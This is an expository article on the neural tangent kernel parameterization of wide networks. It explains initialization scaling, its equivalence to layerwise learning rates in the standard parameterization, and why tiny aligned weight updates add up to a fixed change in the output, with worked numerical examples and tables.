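# The NTK parameterization of wide neural networks and its infinite-width limit

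## Wide networks, random initial weights and what a sensible limit requires

The NTK parameterization is a rule for writing and initializing the weights of a neural network so that training has a well-defined limit as the layers grow infinitely wide. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and built a theory of training on it. Infinitely wide networks are easier to study than real ones because random fluctuations average out with enough neurons in a layer, and equations that are intractable at finite width can become solvable.

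### The network and its initial weights

A fully connected network maps an input x, a list of d numbers, to an output f(x) through one or more hidden layers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the d inputs by its own d weights and adds the products. This sum is the neuron's preactivation, h. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, and outputs its activation, φ(h). A common choice of φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each later hidden layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs, and the output layer computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. The number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, n. Most networks also add a trainable constant, the bias, to each preactivation, but the formulas below omit it.

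The weights start as random numbers, since neurons that began with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay copies of one another. How large the random numbers should be depends on how many of them each neuron adds up. Take a neuron with n inputs z₁, …, zₙ, the activations of the layer below, and let its weights W₁, …, Wₙ be independent with mean zero and variance s². Its preactivation is h = W₁z₁ + … + Wₙzₙ. The variances of independent terms add, so

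Var(h) = s²(z₁² + … + zₙ²) = s²nq,

where q is the average of the squared activations, a number that does not grow with the width. If s = 1, the typical size of h is √(nq), which grows without bound. If s = 1/n, the typical size is √(q/n), and the signal fades to nothing. Only weights of typical size 1/√n, up to a constant factor, keep the preactivation finite and nonzero.

The error compounds with depth. For ReLU, the mean square of the activations is half the variance of the preactivations, so at s = 1 and n = 1000 each layer multiplies the variance by 500 and the typical size by about 22. Three such layers multiply the typical size by about 11,000. With s² = 1/n, often called LeCun initialization, each layer halves the variance at any width. He initialization, a variant for ReLU networks, uses s² = 2/n, which removes this halving.

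A small network will serve as the running example:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢx),

where the sum runs over n hidden neurons and all the aᵢ and wᵢ are independent draws from N(0,1), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each hidden neuron has a single input, so wᵢ needs no rescaling. The output adds up n terms and carries the factor 1/√n. At x = 1 the output has variance ½ whatever the width, because aᵢ² averages 1 and ReLU(wᵢ)² averages ½. A typical initial output is therefore about 0.7 in size, positive or negative. The worked numbers below take it to be 0, which keeps the arithmetic short.

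### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Training adjusts the network to fit known pairs of inputs and targets, and the loss measures how far its outputs are from the targets. For one input x with target y, a standard choice is L = ½(f(x) − y)². The loss for a larger training set is the sum of the losses for each pair. The running example has one training point, x = 1 with target y = 1, so the loss starts at ½.

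Gradient descent changes every trainable parameter ω a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

ω ← ω − η ∂L/∂ω = ω − η(f − y) ∂f/∂ω.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step and is 0.1 in the running example. In the second form of the rule, the error f − y is the same for all parameters, while the derivative ∂f/∂ω measures how sensitive the output is to ω. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes how, in practice, each step usually computes the loss on a small subset of the data, called a mini-batch. Most of the theory begins with steps that use the whole training set.

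Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The update rule becomes the differential equation dω/dt = −η ∂L/∂ω, where t corresponds to the number of ordinary steps. Suppose a model's output is its single parameter, f = ω, which starts at 0 and has a target of 1, with η = 0.1. Each step of gradient descent removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of the error is left after ten steps, compared with e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 for gradient flow at t = 10.

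The two agree closely here because the steps are small. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, object that continuous time is often an unnatural idealization, since people usually train networks with steps as large as they can make them. A step that is too large overshoots the target, and gradient flow cannot overshoot in that way. The difference matters for questions about width because a step size that is safe in a narrow network can be far too large in a wide one.

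### Random sums and aligned sums

The argument relies mostly on two theorems about sums of many random numbers. By the law of large numbers, the average of n independent draws from one distribution approaches the distribution's mean as n grows. By the central limit theorem, if the distribution has mean zero and variance σ², the sum of the draws divided by √n approaches a Gaussian with variance σ², whatever the shape of the original distribution.

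A quantity is "of order nᵃ" if, after division by nᵃ, it typically neither grows without bound nor shrinks to zero as n increases. A quantity of order 1 therefore stays finite and nonzero. The sum of 10,000 numbers, each set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, is typically about 100 in size, because most of the terms cancel. If all 10,000 numbers are +1, the sum is 10,000. In general, a sum of n such terms is of order √n when the signs are random and of order n when they are all equal. The sum is also of order n when the terms vary but have a nonzero mean, because the means add up while the fluctuations around them mostly cancel.

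In a freshly initialized network, the signs of a neuron's weights are unrelated to the activations they multiply, so the preactivation h is a random sum, and a factor of 1/√n keeps it finite as the width n grows. One step of gradient descent makes the weights depend on the activations. The derivative of h with respect to Wⱼ is zⱼ, so the step changes Wⱼ by −η(∂L/∂h)zⱼ. When the same input passes through the network again, this change is multiplied by zⱼ, and each connection contributes zⱼ² times a common factor. These contributions have the same sign, so they add up to an aligned sum of order n times that factor. A rule that keeps random sums finite does not guarantee that this sum stays finite.

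### What a limit of training has to deliver

A useful infinite-width limit has to describe the network during training as well as at the start. In the limit, the initial output must be finite, each training step must change the output by a finite, nonzero amount, and the preactivations in the hidden layers must stay finite throughout training. The rule that updates the network's function at each step must also converge to one that doesn't depend on the width n, because otherwise there is no single infinite network to study.

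Random weights of typical size 1/√n secure the finite initial output and nothing more. The running example shows why if its factor 1/√n moves out of the formula and into the random weights, as in ordinary practice. The network is then f(x) = Σ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢx), where the output weights vᵢ have variance 1/n, and gradient descent acts on the vᵢ directly. At the start this network is statistically identical to the original. Now take one step with η = 0.1, on the output weights alone. The error is −1, so each vᵢ rises by 0.1·ReLU(wᵢ), and the output rises by

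0.1 Σ ReLU(wᵢ)² ≈ 0.05n.

At width 20 the output moves by about 1 and, on average, lands on the target. At width 1000 it moves by about 50, which leaves an error of 49, and the next step overcorrects to an error of about −2401. Gradient flow would not overshoot, but the output would approach the target at a speed proportional to n, so its dynamics would still have no infinite-width limit. In a network with more hidden layers, the first step also shifts hidden preactivations by an amount of order √n, because ∂f/∂h is of order 1/√n and multiplies an aligned sum of order n.

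Experiments agree with this arithmetic. Yang and Hu trained two-hidden-layer ReLU networks of several widths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled images. With the usual initialization and trainable weights, the largest learning rate that worked fell in proportion to 1/n. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020) describes the same problem in terms of the tangent kernel, which diverges as such a network widens.

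The learning rate can also be reduced too much. If it were 0.1/n² instead of 0.1 in the example, the first step would move the output by about 0.05/n, and an infinitely wide network would never learn. Yang and Hu call a scaling "unstable" if preactivations or outputs grow without bound as the width increases, and "trivial" if the function does not change in any finite training time. More than one scaling avoids both failures, and these scalings lead to different kinds of training. According to Lavie and colleagues, the relationship between initialization scale, learning rate and width determines whether an infinitely wide network keeps its internal representations nearly frozen or adapts them to the task. The NTK parameterization is one of the scalings that work. Its trained parameters start with variance one, and the network's formula multiplies them by 1/√n, which shrinks the derivatives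 as well as the initial weights.

### Where the rescaling came from

The study of infinitely wide networks began in the 1990s with Radford Neal's work on Bayesian neural networks, which start from a probability distribution over weights (the prior) and update it using data. A distribution over weights is hard to interpret, so Neal asked what distribution over functions it implies. Neal (2022) restates the answer for one hidden layer in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*. The output at any input is a sum of n independent terms with finite variance, one for each hidden unit, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as n grows. Its distribution reaches a limit if the output weights have a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. The outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian in the same way. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and its mean and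 its covariances between pairs of inputs determine its distribution.

The Gaussian process is simple for the running example. The output is x times a random slope when x is positive, and |x| times another random slope when x is negative. As n grows, the two slopes become independent Gaussian variables, each with variance ½.

Neal also concluded that hidden units are "individually of no importance" in the limit, since each output weight goes to zero. He showed that under priors with heavier tails than the Gaussian, a few units can still have a large effect at infinite width. But the theorem is about networks drawn from a prior. It includes no learning rate and doesn't describe how gradient descent would change such a network.

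The practice of training unit-variance parameters and rescaling them inside the network arose separately, for reasons unrelated to infinite width. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) list two papers from 2017 among its earlier adopters. In one of these, *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, Van Laarhoven (2017) studied networks that normalize each neuron's input, so that multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a constant leaves the function unchanged. The constant still affects training, because doubling the weights halves the gradient and makes the step a quarter as large relative to the weights. The effective learning rate is therefore the learning rate η divided by the squared length of the weight vector. Van Laarhoven proposed resetting that length to 1 after every step. This is closely related to the later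 rescaling, since it treats the scale of the weights as part of the learning rate, but calling it an early adopter is generous because it has no factor of 1/√n in the network.

Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, used such a factor when training image generators. They initialized every weight from N(0,1) and rescaled it at run time by the constant from He's initializer. Their reason was that Adam and RMSProp, popular variants of gradient descent, divide each update by an estimate of its typical size. All parameters therefore move about equally far per step, and those with a wide range take longer to adjust than those with a narrow one. Giving all parameters the same range evens out the learning speed. When they added this change to their system, the average statistical distance between generated and real images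 fell from 7.04 to 4.39 for celebrity faces and from 6.48 to 4.02 for bedrooms (in thousandths). Their argument concerned balance between layers in networks of fixed size, not an infinite-width limit.

Jacot and colleagues included the factor 1/√n in the definition of every layer and described it as "key to obtaining a consistent asymptotic behavior" as the hidden layers widen. The factor changes the derivatives with respect to the weights, and therefore the course of gradient descent, but, as they noted, not the set of functions a network can represent. With this definition they recovered the Gaussian process at initialization for networks of any depth, then derived an equation for how the function changes during training, a question Neal's theorem had left open.

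## The NTK parameterization and how it differs from the standard one

A parameterization specifies which numbers gradient descent changes, which fixed constants multiply them inside the network, and how large they are at the start. In the standard parameterization, the weights start at a typical size of 1/√n, where n is the width. In the NTK parameterization, they start at a typical size of 1, and the network multiplies them by a fixed factor of 1/√n. With the same learning rate, the first training steps of the two networks differ in size by a factor that grows with the width.

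### Definition for a deep network

Take a fully connected network of any depth whose hidden layers all have width n. Let m be the number of inputs to a layer, which is the input dimension d for the first layer and n for every later one. If those inputs are z₁, …, z_m, the preactivation of the layer's i-th neuron is

hᵢ = (σ_w/√m) Σⱼ ωᵢⱼzⱼ + σ_b bᵢ,

where the sum runs over the m inputs. Every ωᵢⱼ and every bᵢ starts as an independent draw from N(0,1). These are the trainable parameters, while σ_w and σ_b are constants that stay fixed during training. In the output layer, the preactivation is the output f(x).

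The effective weight, Wᵢⱼ = σ_w ωᵢⱼ/√m, is the number that multiplies zⱼ. Its initial variance is σ_w²/m, so σ_w² = 1 corresponds to LeCun initialization and σ_w² = 2 to He initialization. The effective bias σ_b bᵢ has initial variance σ_b². Lee and colleagues define the parameterization in this form, and several of their experiments use σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.1. Jacot and colleagues set σ_w = 1 and write β for σ_b. The running example has σ_w = 1 and no biases, with m = 1 in its first layer and m = n in its output layer.

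In the standard parameterization, the preactivation is hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼzⱼ + Bᵢ, with no constants in the formula. The weights Wᵢⱼ start with variance σ_w²/m and the biases Bᵢ with variance σ_b², and gradient descent changes the Wᵢⱼ and Bᵢ directly.

A network's output depends on its parameters only through the effective weights and biases. Under the NTK parameterization, these are independent Gaussians with the same variances as in the standard parameterization. The random function f therefore has the same distribution in both cases, jointly over all inputs and at every width. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) points out that converting between ω and W also matches each network in one parameterization with exactly one network in the other, and that the two compute the same function.

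The two parameterizations differ in their gradients. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) show this in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey*, using the same one-hidden-layer network as the running example.

### One factor from the gradient, one from the conversion

The size of the difference follows from the chain rule. Since W = σ_w ω/√m, a small change in ω changes W by σ_w/√m times as much, and so

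∂L/∂ω = (σ_w/√m) ∂L/∂W.

One step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes the trainable parameter by

Δω = −η (σ_w/√m) ∂L/∂W.

The network's output depends on the effective weight, so this change still has to be converted:

ΔW = (σ_w/√m) Δω = −η (σ_w²/m) ∂L/∂W.

With σ_w = 1, training ω by gradient descent at rate η is the same as training W at rate η/m. The rate is divided by √m twice because the gradient with respect to ω is 1/√m times the gradient with respect to W, and any change in ω is then multiplied by 1/√m to give the change in W. For a bias, the constant is σ_b, which doesn't depend on m, so the equivalent rate is σ_b²η.

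Both factors appear in the update of a single output weight in the running example, with n = 100, a hidden neuron with wᵢ = 1, and the usual error of −1 and learning rate of 0.1. In the NTK network, the derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is 1/√100 = 0.1, so aᵢ rises by 0.01 and the effective weight aᵢ/√100 rises by 0.001. In the standard network, the derivative with respect to the weight is 1, so the weight rises by 0.1, which is 100 times the rise in the NTK network's effective weight.

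Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) derive the same factor by comparing units in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*. An update is the learning rate times a gradient, and a gradient has units of loss divided by weight. For the update to have units of weight, the learning rate must have units of weight squared divided by loss. If one network's weights are smaller than another's by a factor of √n, its learning rate must be smaller by a factor of n.

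The equivalence lasts throughout training. If two networks have the same effective weights, they have the same derivatives ∂L/∂W, so a step at matched learning rates keeps their effective weights equal. The argument holds for any width, depth or differentiable loss, and for mini-batches if both networks use the same ones. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, prove the equivalence formally for gradient flow in networks of any depth. They put the conversion constants for all parameters in one diagonal matrix, so a theorem about one parameterization carries over to the other.

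In Jacot and colleagues' form, with σ_w = 1 and σ_b = β, the correspondence is as follows.

| Parameters | Constant in the NTK formula | NTK learning rate | Equivalent standard learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | 1/√d | η | η/d |
| Weights of all later layers | 1/√n | η | η/n |
| Biases | β | η | β²η |

The NTK parameterization is thus the standard one with a separate learning rate for each kind of layer. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) extends this conclusion to the other common ways of scaling a network with its width, which "effectively only induce layerwise learning rates".

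Papers differ in where they put the constants. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues give the trainable weights an initial variance of σ_w², keep only 1/√m in the formula, and put no constant in front of the biases. The initial network is the same as before, but the equivalent standard learning rates are now η/m for weights and η for biases, without the factors σ_w² and σ_b². The same learning rate can therefore give different training speeds under the two definitions, although the dependence on width is the same in both.

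Lee and colleagues give the conversion in the opposite direction. They start from a standard network in which all parameters share the rate η₀/m_max, where m_max is the largest number of inputs to any layer. An NTK network follows exactly the same course of training if the weights of a layer with m inputs have the rate

η_w = η₀ m/(m_max σ_w²)

and the biases have the rate

η_b = η₀/(m_max σ_b²).

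Multiplying the first by σ_w²/m and the second by σ_b² recovers η₀/m_max. In a wide network m_max = n, so the rate for hidden and output weights is η₀/σ_w², which does not depend on the width. The rates for the first layer and the biases are proportional to 1/n. A standard network with one global rate therefore differs from an NTK network with one global rate, and the difference grows with n.

At moderate widths, the choice of parameterization seems to matter little for final accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained networks under both parameterizations on several datasets, with different activation functions and losses, and found similar results when the learning rate for the standard parameterization was about 1/n of the NTK rate. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* reports the same for fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with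 the best of 20 learning rates for each. Park and colleagues had found that convolutional networks generalized worse under the NTK parameterization, but the later experiments did not consistently reproduce this.

### One training step under three recipes

In the standard form of the running example, the output weights are vᵢ = aᵢ/√n. The initial error is −1, so the first gradient step changes each parameter by its learning rate times the derivative of the output with respect to it. To first order, each change moves the output by the change times that same derivative, so the output rises by the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's learning rate times its squared derivative.

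In the standard network, the n output weights contribute about n/2 to the sum of squares, which explains the rise of 0.05n in the earlier example. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢ if wᵢ is positive and zero otherwise. About half the wᵢ are positive, and vᵢ² averages 1/n, so the input weights contribute about ½ at any width.

In the NTK network, the derivative with respect to aᵢ is ReLU(wᵢ)/√n, and the squares of these derivatives add up to about ½ instead of n/2. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is unchanged, because the first layer has a single input and its constant is 1. Both layers now contribute about ½ to the total sum of squared derivatives.

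Multiplying these sums by the learning rates gives the change in output after one step.

| Recipe | From the output layer | From the input layer | Total at n = 100 | Total at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rate 0.1 | 0.05n | 0.05 | about 5 | about 500 |
| Standard, rate 0.1/n | 0.05 | 0.05/n | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| NTK, rate 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The first-order estimate is very accurate here because the main correction, from the two layers changing at once, is proportional to the initial output, which is 0. The figures are averages over random initial weights. In the NTK network, the actual change typically differs from 0.1 by about 17 percent at n = 100 and by less than 2 percent at n = 10,000.

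### Why a fixed rate fails in the standard parameterization

The overshoot in the table's first row grows with the width, so any fixed learning rate will overshoot if the network is wide enough. A rate of 0.001 would be safe at n = 100 but would overshoot at n = 10,000, where the first step would move the output by 5.

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) trace the failure of deep networks to the output layer as well. The change in the output weights again produces an aligned sum of n terms, so the learning rate must fall at least as fast as 1/n for the output to stay finite.

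They also show that the harm from a diverging output depends on the loss. Under the squared loss, the gradient grows with the output, so training diverges at any learning rate that falls more slowly than 1/n. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, first converts the outputs into probabilities. Its gradient depends on the differences between these probabilities and the labels, which never exceed 1, however large the outputs become. In networks with at least two hidden layers, the loss and the hidden activations then stay finite for rates that fall as slowly as 1/√n, even though the outputs diverge. This helps explain why practitioners can train wide classifiers at rates that seem too high for the theory. At a fixed rate, however, the hidden activations and gradients diverge under cross-entropy too.

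In the NTK parameterization, the constants in the formula supply the factor of 1/n that the standard parameterization needs in its learning rate. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives the condition for stable training in both parameterizations. For wide NTK networks under the squared loss, the learning rate must stay below a threshold that does not depend on the width n, and for standard networks it must stay below that threshold divided by n. Park and colleagues ran most of their experiments with NTK networks because one learning rate could train networks of different widths.

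A learning rate that is stable at every width may not always give the best test accuracy. Park and colleagues searched for the learning rate and mini-batch size that gave the highest test accuracy in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (residual networks have connections that skip layers). Without batch normalization, which rescales activations using the statistics of each mini-batch, the best ratio of learning rate to batch size stayed constant as standard networks widened but rose in proportion to the width n in NTK networks. These results are consistent because converting from the standard to the NTK parameterization multiplies the learning rate by n. However, the largest stable learning rate for NTK networks does not rise with n, so wider NTK networks eventually needed smaller batches to reach their best ratio.

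### What a single global rate leaves untrained

Dividing the global learning rate by n also stops the blow-up, and it is simpler than changing the network's formula. However, it also shrinks the input layer's contribution to the output's movement, which was already 0.05 at every width. The second row of the table shows that the output still moves by 0.05 after the division, but the input layer supplies only 1 percent of that movement at n = 100 and 0.01 percent at n = 10,000. In the limit, changes to the input weights have no effect on the output, so training effectively adjusts only the output layer.

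Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove for the general case that, in a deep standard network with the global rate η₀/n, the contributions of the first layer and of all biases to the change in output vanish as n grows. The weights of the later layers contribute as they do under the NTK parameterization. This qualifies a result of Lee and colleagues, who showed that standard networks also have a well-defined infinite-width limit when all parameters share the rate η₀/n. In that limit, the first layer and biases do not train. Giving the first layer the rate η₀/d and the biases the rate η₀ restores their contributions.

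A standard network trains its first layer more slowly than an NTK network does only when the width n exceeds the input dimension d, because the global rate η₀/n is d/n times the rate that layer would have under the NTK parameterization. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the standard network trains its first layer about three times as fast at width 1,000 and more slowly only at widths above 3,072. The rate for the biases is too small by a factor of n at any width, compared with the rate η₀ that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues recommend.

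*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with using a single learning rate when a network has several hidden layers. Under common assumptions, a rate proportional to 1/√n is large enough to change the hidden activations noticeably, but it makes the output grow without bound as n increases. A rate proportional to 1/n keeps the output stable, but the changes in the hidden activations shrink toward zero.

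The NTK parameterization also has this second problem. Its hidden layers have the equivalent rate η/n, the same as its output layer, and their activations move less and less as the network widens. Its advantage over the global rate η₀/n is limited to the first layer and the biases, which keep a non-vanishing share in the change of the output because many small movements in the hidden neurons add up.

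### The factor β and the learning rate of 1.0

The constant β in front of the biases determines how much they contribute to learning. Let g = ∂L/∂h be the derivative of the loss with respect to one neuron's preactivation. In Jacot and colleagues' form, a gradient step with learning rate η changes the preactivation by −ηgq through the weights, where q is the average squared input to the neuron, and by −ηgβ² through the bias. The weights and the bias therefore contribute in the ratio q to β², whatever the width.

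In a standard network with one global learning rate, the ratio is nq to 1, because the weights' contributions add up over n connections and each neuron has only one bias. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* makes the same comparison and concludes that biases should matter less for training as these networks widen. The factor 1/√n removes the weights' growing advantage. With β = 1 and q close to 1, a single bias would influence its neuron as much as all n weights together. Jacot and colleagues introduced β to correct this side effect.

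They chose β = 0.1, which makes the ratio 100q to 1, as in a standard network of width 100. Their learning rate of 1.0 looks very high by ordinary standards, but at n = 100 it is equivalent to a standard rate of 1.0/100 = 0.01 for the weights and 0.1² × 1.0 = 0.01 for the biases. This is why they say these settings behave much like a classical network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01. At n = 10,000, the largest width in their experiments, the equivalent rate is 0.0001 for the weights and still 0.01 for the biases.

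The resemblance is not exact even at width 100. Some of the experiments use inputs with only two coordinates, which gives the first-layer weights an equivalent learning rate of 1.0/2 = 0.5 instead of 0.01. The effective biases start with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the biases of the classical network in the comparison start either with standard deviation 1 or at zero.

A larger β can slow training. The output layer's bias shifts the output equally for every input, so a large β makes the network learn a constant shift faster relative to everything else. Jacot and colleagues measured how fast a very wide network learns different patterns on 512 handwritten digits from MNIST. The fastest pattern was almost constant across the images, and the network learned it about 42 times as fast as the next one. With β = 1.0, the gap was about ten times as large. The fastest pattern limits how large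 a training step can be while remaining stable, so a larger gap means the other patterns take more steps to learn.

The value of β can be chosen freely, and some choices undo part of what the parameterization provides. Park and colleagues set it to 1/√m in each layer, so it shrinks with the width. The equivalent learning rate for the biases is then η/m, the same as for the weights of that layer. With this choice, the later layers train exactly like those of a standard network at the learning rate η/n, and the influence of their biases vanishes in the infinite-width limit.

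### Limits of the equivalence

The conversion of learning rates assumes that the loss depends only on the network's outputs. L2 regularization breaks this assumption by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared trainable parameters. With σ_w = 1, ω² equals mW², so the same penalty is m times as strong on the effective weights of an NTK network. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* reports that L2 regularization helped NTK networks more than standard ones, by up to 6 percent. Multiplying the penalty on each layer of a standard network by m makes the two equivalent again, and doing so improved the standard networks' performance.

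The equivalence also assumes plain gradient descent, in which the update is proportional to the gradient. Adam's rescaling of each update cancels the factor of 1/√m from the gradient, leaving only the one from converting ω back to W. Everett and colleagues work out that, under Adam, an NTK learning rate of η corresponds to a standard rate of order η/√n in the hidden and output layers, rather than η/n. An NTK network that is stable at a fixed rate under gradient descent can therefore become unstable at a fixed rate under Adam as its width grows.

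## Why each weight barely moves while the output changes by a fixed amount

In the running example, one training step under the NTK parameterization moves the output by about 0.1 at both width 100 and width 10,000, although each weight in the wider network moves only a tenth as far. The output is a sum over all the neurons, and gradient descent changes every weight in the direction that brings this sum closer to the target. The effects of these changes on the output therefore add up instead of cancelling, and their total stays constant as the width n grows.

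### One step through one hidden layer

Let zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ) be the activation of neuron i at the training input x = 1. The output is then f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢzᵢ, and its derivatives are

∂f/∂aᵢ = zᵢ/√n, and ∂f/∂wᵢ = aᵢ/√n if wᵢ > 0 and zero otherwise.

Both derivatives are of order 1/√n, because aᵢ and zᵢ are of order 1 at the start. Gradient descent multiplies them by −η(f − y), which is 0.1 in the first step:

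Δaᵢ = 0.1zᵢ/√n, and Δwᵢ = 0.1aᵢ/√n for neurons with wᵢ > 0.

The typical size (root mean square) of each change is about 0.07/√n. The weights start at a typical size of 1, so this is also their typical relative change. Golikov and colleagues contrast this with the standard parameterization at a fixed learning rate, where the output weights start at order 1/√n but change by order 1. At n = 10,000, a typical output weight there starts at about 0.01, and the first step changes it by about 0.07, seven times its initial size.

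With ReLU, the activation of an active hidden neuron changes by as much as its input weight does, so Δzᵢ = Δwᵢ, which is again of order 1/√n. Yang and Hu find the same order for other activation functions. The changes are this small because the derivative of the output with respect to an activation is the effective output weight, aᵢ/√n, and the other factors in the step are of order 1.

The new output is (1/√n) Σ (aᵢ + Δaᵢ)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the old one leaves

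Δf = (1/√n) Σ Δaᵢzᵢ + (1/√n) Σ aᵢΔzᵢ + (1/√n) Σ ΔaᵢΔzᵢ.

The first sum, (0.1/n) Σ zᵢ², is the effect of changing the output weights alone. The second, (0.1/n) times the sum of aᵢ² over the active neurons, is the effect of changing the activations alone. Each is about 0.05, and they are the two layers' contributions from the earlier comparison of recipes. Each term in the last sum is a product of two small changes, and the sum is negligible in a wide network.

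### Why the small changes add up

To first order, a change in any parameter ω moves the output by

Δω · ∂f/∂ω = −η(f − y)(∂f/∂ω)².

Each derivative is squared, so its sign doesn't affect the parameter's contribution. If the output is below the target, f − y is negative, and every parameter's contribution is positive or zero, whatever the sign of the weight.

For example, two neurons in a network of width 10,000 might both have wᵢ = 1 but have output weights of 2 and −2. The first neuron initially adds 0.02 to the output. After the step, its output weight is 2.001 and its wᵢ is 1.002, so it adds 0.02005. The second neuron initially subtracts 0.02. Its output weight becomes −1.999 and its wᵢ becomes 0.998, so it subtracts only 0.01995. Each neuron's change raises the output by 0.00005. The average increase over all neurons, including the inactive ones, is 0.00001, so the 10,000 neurons together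 raise the output by 0.1.

The output would change much less if the weights moved by the same amounts in random directions. Each contribution would still be of order 1/n, but a sum of n terms of that size with random signs is only of order 1/√n. The last column of the table gives the typical change in output if a coin toss decided the sign of each weight's change.

| Width n | Typical change of each aᵢ | Change of the output | Change of the output with random signs |
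|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.1 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 0.1 | 0.00017 |

The small weight changes produce a fixed change in the output because they are aligned, so their effects add up instead of canceling. A million random changes of 0.00007 would have almost no effect, which is why the result seems paradoxical if we judge aligned changes as if they were random. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares this mechanism to waves, describing very small parameter changes that "interfere positively".

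*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses duplicated neurons as a thought experiment about width. Suppose we replace every neuron in the running example with 100 identical copies and adjust the factor 1/√n to the new width, making it a tenth as large. The initial output is still 0. Each copy's weights have derivatives a tenth as large as the original's, so they move a tenth as far, and each copy contributes a hundredth as much to the change in output. Together, the 100 copies contribute the same change as the original neuron. A real wide network has independent neurons instead of copies, but the same scaling holds on average.

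With several training points, each parameter's change is a sum of one such term per point. The number of points does not grow with n, so the change is still of order 1/√n. Only the term from a point's own error is certain to move the output at that point in the right direction, while the terms from other points can help, hurt or do nothing. In the running example, a step on x = 1 has no effect on the output at x = −1, because the neurons active at −1 have negative wᵢ and receive no update. The tangent kernel measures how much a step on one input changes the output at another.

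### The count for each layer of a deep network

A second hidden layer introduces a matrix of n² weights between the two hidden layers. Extend the running example to

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ ReLU(hᵢ), with hᵢ = (1/√n) Σ ωᵢⱼ ReLU(wⱼx),

where the first sum runs over the neurons i of the second hidden layer and the second over the neurons j of the first. All parameters start as draws from N(0,1), and zⱼ now stands for the activations of the first hidden layer. The chain rule gives the derivatives layer by layer, starting from the output.

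An output weight aᵢ has the derivative ReLU(hᵢ)/√n, which is of order 1/√n as before.

A hidden weight ωᵢⱼ affects the output f through only one preactivation, hᵢ. The derivative of f with respect to hᵢ is aᵢ/√n if the neuron is active, and the derivative of hᵢ with respect to ωᵢⱼ is zⱼ/√n. Their product, aᵢzⱼ/n, is of order 1/n because the weight's own layer and the output layer each contribute a factor of 1/√n.

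An input weight wⱼ affects the output through all n neurons of the second hidden layer, and each path carries two factors of 1/√n. The derivative of the output with respect to wⱼ is (1/n) Σ aᵢωᵢⱼ, summed over the active neurons of that layer. The signs of these terms are random at initialization, so the sum is of order √n and the derivative is of order 1/√n.

Each layer's contribution to the change in output is η times the error times the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's weights. The input and output layers each have n weights, with squared derivatives of order 1/n, so each sum is of order 1. The hidden layer has n² weights, with squared derivatives of order 1/n², so its sum is also of order 1. With ReLU and these initial values, all three sums are about ¼.

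| Layer | Number of weights | Typical derivative | Typical change of a weight at n = 10,000 | Contribution to the change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | n | 0.5/√n | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| Hidden | n² | 0.5/n | 0.000005 | 0.025 |
| Output | n | 0.5/√n | 0.0005 | 0.025 |

The output rises by about 0.075 at any width, and the hidden weights supply a third of this although each moves a hundred times less than an input or output weight. They depend even more on alignment than the other layers do. With random signs, their total contribution would be of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the input or output weights. Adding more hidden layers does not change the orders of magnitude, because each new matrix also has n² weights with derivatives of order 1/n.

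In a worked example, Yang and Hu train only the middle matrix of a network with two hidden layers and no activation function. They take one training step and let the width n grow. They use the standard parameterization with a learning rate proportional to 1/n, which is equivalent to the NTK parameterization for these weights. The hidden preactivations change by order 1/√n, but the output changes by the learning-rate constant times the error times the squared length of the input. With the running example's numbers, training the middle matrix alone therefore changes the output by 0.1.

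Changes in a hidden neuron's n incoming weights also add n terms of order n^(−3/2) to its preactivation. These terms all have the same sign, so their sum is of order 1/√n. Changes in the layer below add another contribution of the same order. Each hidden neuron's preactivation therefore changes by a small but coordinated amount, and the output layer sums the effects of these changes over all n neurons.

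The same count applies to the hidden biases. Each has a derivative of order 1/√n, like an input weight, and each layer has n of them, so together they also contribute an amount of order 1. The output bias is an exception because its derivative is the constant β at every width. With β = 0.1, the first step moves it by 0.01 however wide the network is.

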